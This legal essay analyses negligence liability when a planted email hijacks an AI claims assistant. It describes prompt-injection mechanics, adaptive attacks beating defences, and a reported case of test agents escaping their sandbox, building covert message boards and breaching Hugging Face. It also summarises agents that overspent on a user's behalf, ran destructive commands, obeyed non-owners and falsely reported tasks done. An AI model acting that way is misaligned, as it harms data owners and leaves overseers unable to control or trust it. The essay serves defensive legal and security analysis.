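No court has decided when manipulation by an outsider became foreseeable, and the date would differ from one defendant to another. A model provider could hardly have claimed ignorance after early 2023. For a software firm selling an assistant that reads email, June 2025 seems the latest plausible date, since EchoLeak affected a leading product of that type and the trade press covered it widely.

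A large home insurer has a somewhat better excuse for not foreseeing manipulation, because its business is insurance. In the summer of 2025, it could perhaps have said that it relied on its supplier. By the end of that year, a national security agency and two of the best-known model providers had published the same warning, and an insurer with an information security department would struggle to explain missing all three. A small broker might be excused for longer, and what it knew might depend mainly on what the integrator told it.

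A company that installed its assistant in March 2025 cannot rely only on what it knew then, because a reasonable company responds to new dangers in equipment it is still using. If the theft happened in October 2026, the relevant knowledge is what a reasonable insurer would have had early enough to act on before the theft.

These dates are based on the public record and could be earlier if the insurer learned of the risk privately. For example, a penetration test (an attack that a company commissions on its own systems) might have shown in 2024 that a planted sentence could redirect the assistant. A claimant usually cannot see the results of such a test before suing.

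### The argument from unpredictable agents

Yao, the legal scholar who wrote *Acting with AI*, thinks that agents seriously strain the idea of foreseeability. In American law, proximate cause is the requirement that a harm be closely enough connected to the defendant's carelessness to hold the defendant responsible. This usually means the harm must be foreseeable. But a developer can't predict which false statement a model will produce, and a user can't predict which sequence of tools an agent will choose. If neither can foresee the specific mechanism, Yao argues, proximate cause becomes in practice "a legal fiction applied retroactively" and no longer places any real limit on liability.

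Yao cites a March 2026 *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). The organisers threatened to bar Heyneman when he said he couldn't pay, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. He had authorised the agent to arrange access, but not to buy a sponsorship.

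A defendant could use Yao's point to argue that nobody could foresee the agent's route to the harm, so nobody's carelessness was the proximate cause. Yao doesn't go that far, and fears that courts will either leave victims uncompensated or expose developers to highly unpredictable claims.

The usual reply is that the law does not require anyone to foresee exactly how a harm will happen. Yao attributes a version of it to the legal scholar Anat Lior, who argued in 2024 that failures of AI systems are foreseeable as a class even if the particular failure is not. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care. The remaining objection is that it gives a court no basis for dividing fault among several parties. That is a real problem, but mostly for the insurer, the integrator and the model provider. The reply is enough for a customer who only needs to show that the insurer should have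 expected the theft.

Yao does warn, though, that if "something will go wrong with the agent" counts as a kind of harm, every accident is foreseeable. American courts often avoid this by limiting liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. Suppose an injected instruction makes the assistant send a claimant 3,000 text messages, her phone battery dies, and she can't call an ambulance. The insurer may have been careless to let the assistant write to anyone without a check, because that risked leaks and fraud, but a court would probably say that the delayed ambulance lies outside those risks.

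An injected agent's possible actions are also easier to predict than the Davos negotiation was. An attacker can phrase an instruction in countless ways, but can only make the agent do what its tools and permissions allow. The insurer could have listed those actions in an afternoon: open any file, send any message, and perhaps change a booking. It did not need to predict the attacker's wording to foresee what the agent could do under someone else's instructions.

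Yao proposes that courts use the agent's log to classify the step that caused harm. The court would ask whether the log contains a human objective, whether a chain of ordinary means and ends connects that objective to the harmful step, whether the agent's permissions covered the step, and whether the step crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. In the insurer's case, the objective was to answer claims mail, and no such chain connects that objective to sending 200,000 files to a stranger, which the agent's permissions allowed and nobody confirmed.

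Under Yao's scheme, an agent that pursues a new aim with no such connection is in "autonomous drift". The user would not be liable for what the agent did, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. This fits injection poorly, because the assistant's new aim came from an outsider's email and the insurer had chosen to let the assistant act on email with full permissions. None of Yao's four main examples involves an outsider planting instructions, so it is unclear whether the scheme should apply to such a case.

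The proposal also depends on the kind of foreseeability that Yao finds unsatisfying. It would require developers to build in checks at "foreseeable high-risk transitions", such as payments or messages to third parties. To identify those transitions, developers must predict the general type of harm.

### California's bar on the autonomy defence

AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code. It forbids the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The law applies to all three companies behind the claims assistant.

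AB 316 would matter less in a prompt injection case than it might appear, because it does not forbid the insurer's natural defence that a criminal caused the harm. Defendants could also still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, and every claimant would still have to show carelessness.

California's ban on blaming the machine could block an argument that blames both the attacker and the machine. The insurer might say that the attacker only wrote some words, that the model then decided to obey them, and that nobody controls what a model decides. The second half of that argument closely resembles the forbidden defence, so a California judge would have to decide whether the insurer was blaming the attacker or the machine.

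### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Both lawsuits that followed depend heavily on what OpenAI had reason to expect.

OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but they exploited an unknown flaw in a service there and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access, KQED reported. They thought Hugging Face was likely to have the answers to their test. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face's investigation also pointed to an attempt to get test answers and found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

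Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit based in New York, sued on 29 September 2026. As Bot Mutiny summarises its complaint, there had been warnings for weeks:

- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a software tool called Artifactory, which they had also turned into a covert message board.
- On 26 June they took administrator control of that tool.
- On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised tool offline, and on 7 July it resumed the tests. The agents soon built another message board.
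- On 10 and 11 July they used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's servers.

According to LASST's complaint, as described in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), about 1,200 agents communicated through the hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had run the tests without the classifiers that normally stop a model from pursuing high-risk cyber activity.

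LASST's main allegation goes beyond foreseeability. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which covers people who "knowingly" access a system without permission. It therefore alleges, as Lotz reports, that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access either with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness". LASST cites the earlier escapes as evidence, and relies on AB 316 to prevent OpenAI from arguing that the agents, not the company, did the hacking.

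California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November in a case centred on foreseeability. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably, deliberately removed safeguards during testing, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also uses the company's own public statements against it, since it had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A claimant could use vendors' statements about prompt injection in the same way.

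OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the incident serious and LASST's suit "completely without merit". He said California's suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and he pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The point about other laboratories might persuade a court that OpenAI was no worse than its competitors, but it could hurt the company on foreseeability, because a reasonable laboratory would expect a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

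Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026, so the allegations and the responses to them remain untested. LASST could also lose without the court deciding what OpenAI should have foreseen, because LASST must show that the incident injured LASST itself. The injury it alleges is the staff time it spent briefing regulators and the public. Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, is not a party.

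The largest difference for a company like the insurer is that no outsider manipulated OpenAI's agents. OpenAI therefore can't argue that a criminal's free choice came between its conduct and the harm, and a court could rule against it without considering when such a choice excuses a careless company. In the terms of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, the case involves autonomous action rather than misuse.

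Both plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, but the state also claims public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that the public shares. LASST wants an injunction and no damages. Xinhua reports that California wants court orders, civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution, and the surrender of profits. Neither claim requires the court to decide what reasonable care a deployer owes to the people whose data it holds.

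The suits may be more useful as a guide to evidence. Public warnings show that a danger exists somewhere, whereas LASST and California can point to events inside OpenAI's own systems weeks before the attack. The insurer might have similar records. If its logs showed that in March the assistant had tried to send a customer's file to an unknown address after reading an email, and failed only because the address had a typo, a jury would not need to hear about EchoLeak to find that the insurer could have foreseen the manipulation.

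## Which precautions work, and when leaving one out is unreasonable

An insurer that can foresee that a stranger's email could direct its AI assistant must take reasonable steps against this kind of prompt injection. It doesn't have to take every step an engineer could suggest, so a claimant must name a precaution the insurer left out and show that a reasonable company would have taken it. Training and filters make an injection less likely to succeed, and limits on the agent's data and tools reduce the damage if one does. Requiring human approval lets people stop a harmful action before it happens, and logging helps them notice one sooner.

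### Training and filters

A model provider can train a model on simulated attacks and reward it for ignoring them. The provider can also add classifiers, which are separate programs that look for signs of an injection. In a submission to the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic (2026) said it uses both, and that its classifiers examine the incoming text, the model's output and the model's internal activity. The home insurer can't retrain someone else's model, but it can choose one that resists attacks well and put its own filter in front of it.

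Published defences may offer little protection against an attacker who adapts to them. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's rules). The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When the attacker could study each defence and keep adjusting the attack, at considerable expense, attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

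The difference came largely from the testing. A defence can do very well against a fixed set of old attacks and badly against someone who changes the attack when it fails. A criminal writing to the insurer would probably have less money than the researchers and know less about the filter, so 90 per cent is not an estimate of the insurer's risk. But since that paper appeared, companies have had little reason to trust a near-zero figure from a fixed test.

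A filter can also miss attacks that take effect later. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and Anthropic warns that an attacker can plant a misleading statement that the agent saves as a fact. The agent may then act on the note weeks after the filter let through the email it came from. Anthropic based this warning on its own security research, not on attacks it had seen in use.

### What the 2026 tests measured

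Newer models resist injection far better than those of 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports how often an attacker could get the model to follow an injected instruction while coding, using tools, browsing, or operating a computer through its graphical interface. Anthropic tested the public version, in which an older model may answer instead when a classifier blocks a request. On an external benchmark for indirect injection, Fable 5.1 was the most robust model Anthropic had produced.

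Earlier models had already improved a great deal. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026) cites system card results for Mythos 5's sister model, Fable 5. In coding tests that allowed 200 attempts per scenario, adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time against Fable 5, compared with 2.09 per cent against the earlier Opus 4.8.

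OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 per cent on direct injection and 97.13 per cent on indirect injection, according to Auton AI News' *EU AI Enforcement Tightens as Enterprise Gaps Widen* (2026). If the score is the share of attacks that failed, almost three in a hundred indirect attacks succeeded. OpenAI and Anthropic ran different attacks on different tasks, so a rate seven times Fable 5's would not mean that GPT-6 Sol is seven times as vulnerable. Anthropic wrote in April that the industry has no rigorous, standard way to compare how well agents resist injection.

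An agent's vulnerability to attack can depend more on its setting than on the model. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attacks failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and within 200 attempts the attacker got through in 78.6 per cent of cases. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure fell to 57.1 per cent. If an integrator quotes only the coding result to a home insurer, the insurer learns almost nothing about how well the agent would resist attacks when handling a claims inbox.

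*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, comes closer to the insurer's kind of work. It gives models long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, while attackers try to steal data, install ransomware or tamper with systems. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which no other benchmark it knows of had breached. Because PromptArmor has a commercial reason to find weaknesses and the model providers have one to find few, a careful buyer would want both sets of results.

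### Why a low rate can mislead

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of succeeding, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.99^100). With a failure rate like the one reported for GPT-6 Sol on indirect attacks, about 24 independent attempts would give the attacker an even chance of getting in, and sending 24 emails costs almost nothing.

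Real attempts are rarely independent, as the Opus 4.6 results show. If each attempt on the graphical interface had a separate 17.8 per cent chance, the attacker would have passed 78.6 per cent by the eighth attempt and been almost certain to succeed by the 200th. The formula overstates the danger, probably because the average combined easy cases with very hard ones. Once the attacker has succeeded in the easy cases, more attempts at the hard ones achieve little.

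It understates the danger when the attacker learns from earlier attempts. The claims assistant replies to its mail, and a patient attacker may learn from each reply how the assistant handled the last message. Each attempt is then more likely to succeed than the one before.

Failures can also happen at many companies at once. Anthropic points out in the Fable 5.1 card that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If agents share a model and a filter and have similar permissions, the email will tend to work on all of them or none. This may not raise any one insurer's risk, but an integrator that supplies 300 insurers could face 300 thefts in a morning, so it has a stronger reason to take precautions.

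The same problem reduces the value of a second filter. Two filters that each miss 10 per cent of attacks will together miss only 1 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated. If they rely on similar signs, they may both miss nearly the same 10 per cent, and an adaptive attacker will search for text that gets past both. Anthropic accordingly recommends combining different kinds of control rather than adding more of one kind.

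### Limits on what the agent can reach

In its submission to NIST, Anthropic argues that companies pay too much attention to whether an attacker can fool the model and too little to what happens if one does. A model fooled by an injection may do no harm in a sandbox (a closed-off environment with few tools), but a great deal if it has stored passwords and broad access to files. A claimant whose insurer had relied only on the model to resist attacks could cite this argument, since it comes from a company that sells models.

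If the claims assistant can open only the sender's own file and write only to the address in it, everyone else's files are safe even when nobody recognises the attack. Ordinary software refuses the request for a second file, however persuasive the planted paragraph was. The software has to enforce this limit, because an instruction telling the model never to open other customers' files is text in the same input as the planted paragraph, and an attacker may be able to override it.

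Narrow permissions limit some products more than others. Anthropic notes that a company can tightly restrict an agent with a single job, whereas a general assistant needs wide access to be useful. The claims assistant has a single job, and it seldom needs one customer's file to answer another customer's question about a roof. When it does, perhaps because a leak has damaged two insured flats, an employee can open the other file.

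A more ambitious design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). For a request about the leaking roof, it would work roughly like this:

1. One model sees only the insurer's trusted request. It writes a short program: read the email, find the policy number, open that file, draft a reply to the policyholder.
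2. A second model reads the email and extracts the policy number. It has no tools, so a planted instruction can't make it do anything else.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from. If a step would send a customer's file to an address taken from an untrusted email, the software blocks it.

The planted paragraph might still produce a wrong policy number, but it can't add a step to the program. This protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77 per cent with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. Someone also has to write the rules about which information may go where. The design works poorly when the email itself determines what needs doing, as a long complaint about three different claims might, because the agent can't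 settle its plan in advance.

Whether an insurer should use such a design depends on more than its seven-point loss on a benchmark. The loss would be small compared with the benefit of keeping 200,000 files safe if employees could handle the extra failures cheaply, but it might be serious if most of those failures were urgent claims.

### What happens to agents without limits

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied AI agents with little protection beyond their training. They gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with them, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

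The group documented eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and mistook an impostor for their owner. One agent needed to protect a secret in an email but had no tool for deleting messages, so it disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not.

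Some attacks failed. When an injection was broadcast to several agents, they identified it as a policy violation, and agents also refused to help forge email. The study gives no failure rate because the researchers were looking for weaknesses, and one example is enough to prove that one exists. Both models now have successors. The agents also had unrestricted tools and could rewrite their own operating instructions, which is far more freedom than an insurer should allow.

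The study matters to the insurer because of that freedom. The models were capable for their time, and several of the failures took little technical skill to cause, only a plausible message from someone the agent should not have obeyed. The claims assistant receives messages from such people every day. If its integrator had copied the researchers' settings into a product, a claimant could ask why nobody had restricted the tools.

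### Approval and logs

An employee who saw the assistant about to send thousands of files to an unknown address would certainly stop it. The difficulty is showing the employee that message without also showing them 2,000 others. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant sends 2,000 messages a day and each takes 30 seconds to check. Checking them all would take nearly 17 hours a day, and by the second week the employee would be approving messages without reading them. Anthropic calls this consent fatigue, and adds that a person who has to approve every step might as well do the job themselves.

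If the company holds only messages to addresses not already in the claimant's file, the employee might have 40 a day to review, which would take 20 minutes. This is cheaper, and it also works much better because the employee has time to read them. The same approach suits other actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as changing bank details or deleting a month of a roofing company's appointments.

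The mail tool should enforce the pause whether or not the agent asks for one, because the agent may not recognise when it should ask. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks Claude asks for clarification on 16.4 per cent of its turns, more than twice as often as on the simplest, but cautions that Claude doesn't always stop at the right moment. Shapira and colleagues judged that their agents could not reliably recognise when to defer to their owners. Even an agent that usually asks when it should may see no reason to after accepting an attacker's instruction as genuine.

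Logging can shorten an attack if the logs trigger an alarm, but it can't prevent one by itself. An assistant that normally opens 30 files an hour and suddenly opens 3,000 is easy to detect, and software could cut off its access once it opened 100 in an hour. The records should come from the file system and the mail server. Given the findings in *Agents of Chaos*, an insurer would be unwise to rely on the agent's own account of its actions.

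### Learned Hand and the missing bargee

American lawyers often describe the choice among precautions with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, a tug's crew were adjusting mooring lines in New York Harbor when a barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose. The barge drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and sank with its cargo of flour. The man its owner employed to look after it had been ashore since the previous afternoon. If he had been aboard, he could have reported the leak, and nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat by pumping out the water.

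Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended. He wrote that the answer depends on three things: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He noted that the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, so barges were likely to break loose, and that the man had no good excuse for his absence. It was fair to expect him aboard during daylight working hours. The owner therefore had to bear part of the loss from the sinking.

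The Sedona Conference, an American research institute whose working groups include judges and practising lawyers, adapted this reasoning for stolen data. Under The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021), a company's security is unreasonable if an additional or different control would burden the company and others by less than it would benefit the claimant and others. As a formula:

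B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂

Here B is the burden, P the probability of harm and H its size. The number 1 marks the controls the company had, and the number 2 marks the ones the claimant says it should have had. The left side is the extra burden, and the right side is the expected harm that the change would remove. No court has to use this test, and some statutes may require a different one, but it is more precise than Hand's formula. That formula can be misread as comparing the burden of a precaution with all the expected harm, even if the precaution would remove only a small part of it.

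The burden of a precaution includes more than the price of the software. The Sedona Conference also counts staff time, interruptions to business, lower quality of service, and new dangers that the control creates. For example, encrypting traffic between two computers can hide an attack. If the insurer held every outgoing message for approval, a family with a burst pipe might wait until Monday for the number of an emergency plumber, and a court should count that delay as part of the burden.

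### The insurer's figures

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a theft of all the insurer's customer files would cause $10 million of harm, and the chance of such a theft under its present controls is 5 per cent a year. The expected loss is 5 per cent of $10 million, or $500,000 a year.

Restricting the assistant to the sender's own file would cost $150,000 a year, including the time employees spend on legitimate messages that concern two files. A successful injection could then expose only one customer. Even if that customer suffered $10,000 of harm, the expected loss would be $500 a year. The restriction removes nearly $500,000 of expected loss a year for $150,000, so leaving it out is unreasonable.

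A second filter would cost $200,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a theft from 5 per cent to 4 per cent. That would reduce the expected loss by $100,000 a year. The insurer may reasonably decline to buy the filter, even though it would stop some thefts.

The order of the precautions matters because once the insurer has restricted which files its agent can reach, a theft exposes so little that a second filter would save about $100 a year. A filter is worth most to a company that can't limit what its agent can reach, such as one running a general assistant for its executives.

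These figures also affect causation, which the Sedona test does not address. The second filter would have stopped about one theft in five. A customer who proved that the insurer was careless to omit it would usually also have to show that it would probably have prevented the particular theft, and a one-in-five chance is too low to show that. The restriction on files would have protected every customer except, at most, the one whose file the attacker could still open. Claimants therefore have reason to build their case on the agent's permissions and use a missing filter as supporting evidence.

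### Whether it is careless to deploy the agent at all

A claimant might go further and argue that the insurer was careless as soon as it switched the assistant on, whatever filters it bought. The insurer knew that the assistant would sometimes obey criminals and that nobody could fix this. It could have avoided the danger completely by leaving the assistant off, but used it to save money.

In the English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the road. Balls had reached the road only about six times in some thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been careless because the risk was so small. But claimants can cite Lord Reid's remark that if people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. David C's advice that some systems are a poor use for a language model rests on a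 similar idea.

The usual reply is that switching the assistant off is also a precaution with a burden. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the assistant saves the insurer and its customers $2 million a year in staff time and faster payments. Giving that up to remove $500,000 of expected loss would not be worthwhile. Courts have accepted such reasoning. In *Latimer v AEC* (1953), a flood left a factory floor slippery, the owners spread all the sawdust they had, and a worker slipped on an untreated patch. The House of Lords held that a reasonable employer would not have closed the factory. In England and Wales, the Compensation Act 2006 also allows a court to consider whether requiring a precaution might prevent a "desirable activity".

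The reply defeats the bold claim but helps the insurer less than it may hope. The insurer can restrict the assistant to one file at a time and still keep nearly all of the $2 million, so that sum can't justify giving the assistant access to all 200,000 files. Only the added benefit of wider access counts, and for a claims inbox that is probably very little. In *Latimer*, by contrast, the factory owners had used all their sawdust before they kept the factory open.

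The bold claim can also be right about other agents. If a theft would cause $100 million of harm, the same 5 per cent chance gives an expected loss of $5 million a year. A company that could not limit the agent's access, and gained only $2 million a year from it, should not run it. A claims assistant with narrow permissions is almost certainly not such an agent, but one that controls medical records for a whole region might be.

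Evidence about benefits needs the same scrutiny as evidence about attacks. Anthropic says its internal research found productivity gains of roughly two to three times compared with a year earlier, but Anthropic sells agents and the research covered its own staff. An insurer that wants to rely on an agent's benefits should measure how much faster its own customers get paid.

### Whose losses count

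Divided equally among 200,000 customers, the $10 million of harm comes to $50 each. If a court counted only the harm to the customer who sued, a $150,000 precaution would not be worthwhile. The Sedona test therefore counts harm to others as well as to the claimant, so a single customer can cite the danger to all 200,000. The Sedona Conference acknowledges the objection that someone might base a claim entirely on other people's losses, but it leaves that problem to the separate rules on standing, injury and causation.

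The downstairs neighbour's details are in a claims file too, so harm to him also counts in the calculation. The loss to the retired teacher who paid a false release fee is harder to include, because the Sedona test concerns the security of personal information and the insurer held none of hers. Under Hand's more general formula, a court could count her loss if the insurer owed her a duty. The relevant precaution would then be a rule that the assistant may write only to addresses in the file, which would have protected her. A rule that it may open only one file would not stop it from writing to strangers.

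The Sedona Conference counts only harm for which the law where it occurs allows a remedy. H might be $10 million in a state where customers can recover for distress and the cost of credit monitoring, but $2 million for the same breach in a state that compensates only completed identity theft. The expected loss in the second state is then $100,000 a year, so the insurer could lawfully decline to spend $150,000 on the restriction, even though customers are in the same danger in both states. An insurer with customers in both would be wise to design for the stricter state. Since it probably runs a single system, a court could also count the harm to all its customers together.

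The Sedona Conference suggests that a court may also consider whether the claimant or the public benefited from the activity that put them at risk, and whether an affordable alternative was safer. Policyholders benefit from faster claims, but the neighbour, who gave a statement about someone else's leak, does not. A court might therefore give the insurer's savings less weight if he sues. The basic formula counts a dollar the insurer saves the same as a dollar the neighbour loses, which many people would find unfair.

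### When nobody knows the probability

The 5 per cent is the least reliable number in the example. In *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940), seven years before the barge case, Hand described the same three factors and said that they could hardly be measured in practice.

An attack success rate from a system card is not enough to calculate the yearly chance of a successful attack, which also depends on how many attempts attackers make. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds against the assistant, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in a year is about 5 per cent with 50 attempts and about 39 per cent with 500. A filter that stops one in five of the attacks that would otherwise succeed removes roughly $100,000 of expected loss a year with 50 attempts, as in the example, and about $640,000 with 500. At 500 attempts, refusing to pay $200,000 for the filter becomes unreasonable.

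Nobody publishes reliable counts of attempts against home insurers. In March 2026 Anthropic thought that most criminals still made more money from phishing and ransomware than they could from attacking agents, but it expected this to change. An insurer could have defended a low estimate of attempts that spring. It would need to raise the estimate as attacks became more common, and its own logs would be the best evidence of when they did.

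The case for restricting the files is less sensitive to uncertainty about the chance of theft. If the restriction costs $150,000 and a theft would cause $10 million in harm, the restriction is worthwhile whenever the yearly chance of theft exceeds 1.5 per cent. A claimant only has to persuade the court that the chance was higher than that, so the insurer's expert could dispute whether it was 5 per cent or 39 without changing the result. If the harm were only $2 million, the threshold would rise to 7.5 per cent and the dispute would matter a great deal.

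The Sedona Conference proposes that a court rely on what the company knew or could reasonably have known at the relevant time, normally when the breach occurred. That is hard after a theft, because what was a 5 per cent chance now looks like a certainty that the insurer ignored. A written risk assessment from before the attack can help the insurer show that it weighed the danger honestly, but the same document may prove that it foresaw the theft. American juries rarely hear the formula. The judge usually tells them to decide what a reasonably careful company would have done, and they may find it easier to ask why the assistant had access to 200,000 files when answering a question about one roof.

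## What industry custom and published standards prove

A jury without reliable numbers for the cost-benefit test will look for comparisons. The home insurer will call witnesses to testify that other insurers run their claims assistants in much the same way. The customer suing it will produce documents in which security experts advise against that practice. Both are evidence of what a reasonable company would have done, but courts usually treat neither as conclusive.

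### The tugs without radios

Lawyers call the usual practice of a trade its custom, and following it helps a defendant. If no other insurer takes the precaution the customer proposes, it may be less practical than it sounds in a courtroom. *The Duty of Data Security* (McGeveran, 2019) quotes a 1942 article warning that people outside a trade tend to set impractical standards when they judge conduct that has injured someone. Many people also think it unfair to punish one company for doing what all its competitors do. Evidence of custom hurts an insurer that has fallen behind the others, because it can hardly call a precaution unaffordable when every rival pays for it.

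American lawyers cite *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) for the limits of custom. In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight, in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and two of the barges sank off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of strengthening winds about two hours before the tugs passed the breakwater, but neither tug heard it. The radios on board were the masters' own and did not work, and the tugs' owner had never supplied or checked them.

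Only one line on that coast supplied its tugs with radios. Judge Learned Hand, who would write the barge formula fifteen years later, still held the owner in this case liable. He accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but said "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He wrote that courts decide what the law requires, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

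That famous remark went further than the case needed. Hand found no custom either way, since some tugs had working radios and others did not. He could simply say that the owners who thought a radio necessary were right. The facts also strongly supported requiring a radio. It was cheap and fairly reliable, and it gave warnings a tug could get in no other way. Four other tows had sheltered at the breakwater that afternoon, at least three of them after hearing a milder forecast. Hand valued this evidence highly because those masters had made their choice before anyone had a stake in a lawsuit.

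The question in *The T.J. Hooper* was whether the tugs were seaworthy, but judges now apply the decision to negligence in general, and the case database Go Syfert lists many examples. In *Lees v. Carthage College* (2013), a federal appeals court said that "even formal industry standards are not dispositive as to negligence liability". In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held eye doctors negligent for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. Judges are still reluctant to condemn a whole trade. In a 1996 case about a boatbuilder, another federal appeals court said that it needed good reason to find that the trade had lagged.

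### A custom of broad permissions

Suppose, hypothetically, that 80% of home insurers let their claims assistants open every customer file. One of them, sued by a customer, would argue that it followed normal industry practice. The customer's best reply would be to call a witness from an insurer that restricts its assistant to the sender's own file. If that insurer still pays claims promptly, the restriction is evidently practical, and Hand's narrower reasoning is enough to decide the point.

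The customer could also ask where the custom came from. A common practice is persuasive when many companies have tried the alternatives and independently chose it. But if 300 insurers bought an assistant from one integrator and kept its default settings, their practice reflects a single decision by the integrator, which may have chosen broad access because it made the product easier to install.

The custom's age also matters. Tug owners had long experience of storms, while insurers have had only a few years with agents, and most may not yet have suffered a theft that would make them reconsider. The downstairs neighbour can also object that he didn't choose the insurer and can't take his business elsewhere, so a custom that saves insurers money at his expense could last a long time.

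Custom would help the insurer more if the customer complained about a missing technical defence. CaMeL, the design that keeps untrusted text away from an agent's plan, was developed in a research project and made the agent somewhat less useful. If no insurer had adopted it by the time of the theft, a court would have little reason to think the whole trade had been too slow. Hand was writing about "new and available" devices such as the radio, which a tug owner could buy ready-made.

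### What the published standards recommend

Industry custom is evidence of what companies do, while a published standard is evidence of what some group of experts thought companies should do. A claimant can show that an industry has lagged by pointing to a wide gap between the two.

The standard closest to the insurer's case comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. Volunteers at this non-profit foundation publish lists of the most serious security risks in software. Prompt injection has been first on its list for language model applications since the first edition in 2023. In the 2025 edition, OWASP concedes that it is unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists. It recommends giving a program only the access its task requires (least privilege), requiring human approval for high-risk actions, clearly separating untrusted content, and regularly testing with simulated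 attacks.

A separate entry in that edition, on "excessive agency", describes an assistant that summarises incoming email but whose mail tool can also send messages. A malicious email makes it search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds to the attacker. OWASP suggests a tool that can only read mail, a login with read-only access, or a person who reviews and sends each message. The claims assistant clearly resembles this one, but the insurer could partly answer that its assistant exists to send replies, so a read-only tool would defeat the purpose, and reviewing every reply would be slow. The insurer would still have to explain why it didn't adapt the advice by limiting the addresses the assistant could write to.

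In December 2025 OWASP published a second list of risks, this one for AI agents. Like the first, it is not binding. The first risk is the hijacking of an agent's goals, which includes injection, followed by the misuse of tools and the abuse of identity and privilege. The list also extends least privilege to "least agency", meaning that a company should give an agent no more autonomy than the task needs.

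The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has more official standing but has so far said less about this problem. Under its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a company assigns responsibility for AI ("govern"), identifies the risks ("map"), tests for them ("measure") and deals with what it finds ("manage"). An insurer could follow all four functions and still not know what to do about a planted paragraph. A 2024 companion document on generative AI does name direct and indirect prompt injection and suggests testing a system by attacking it.

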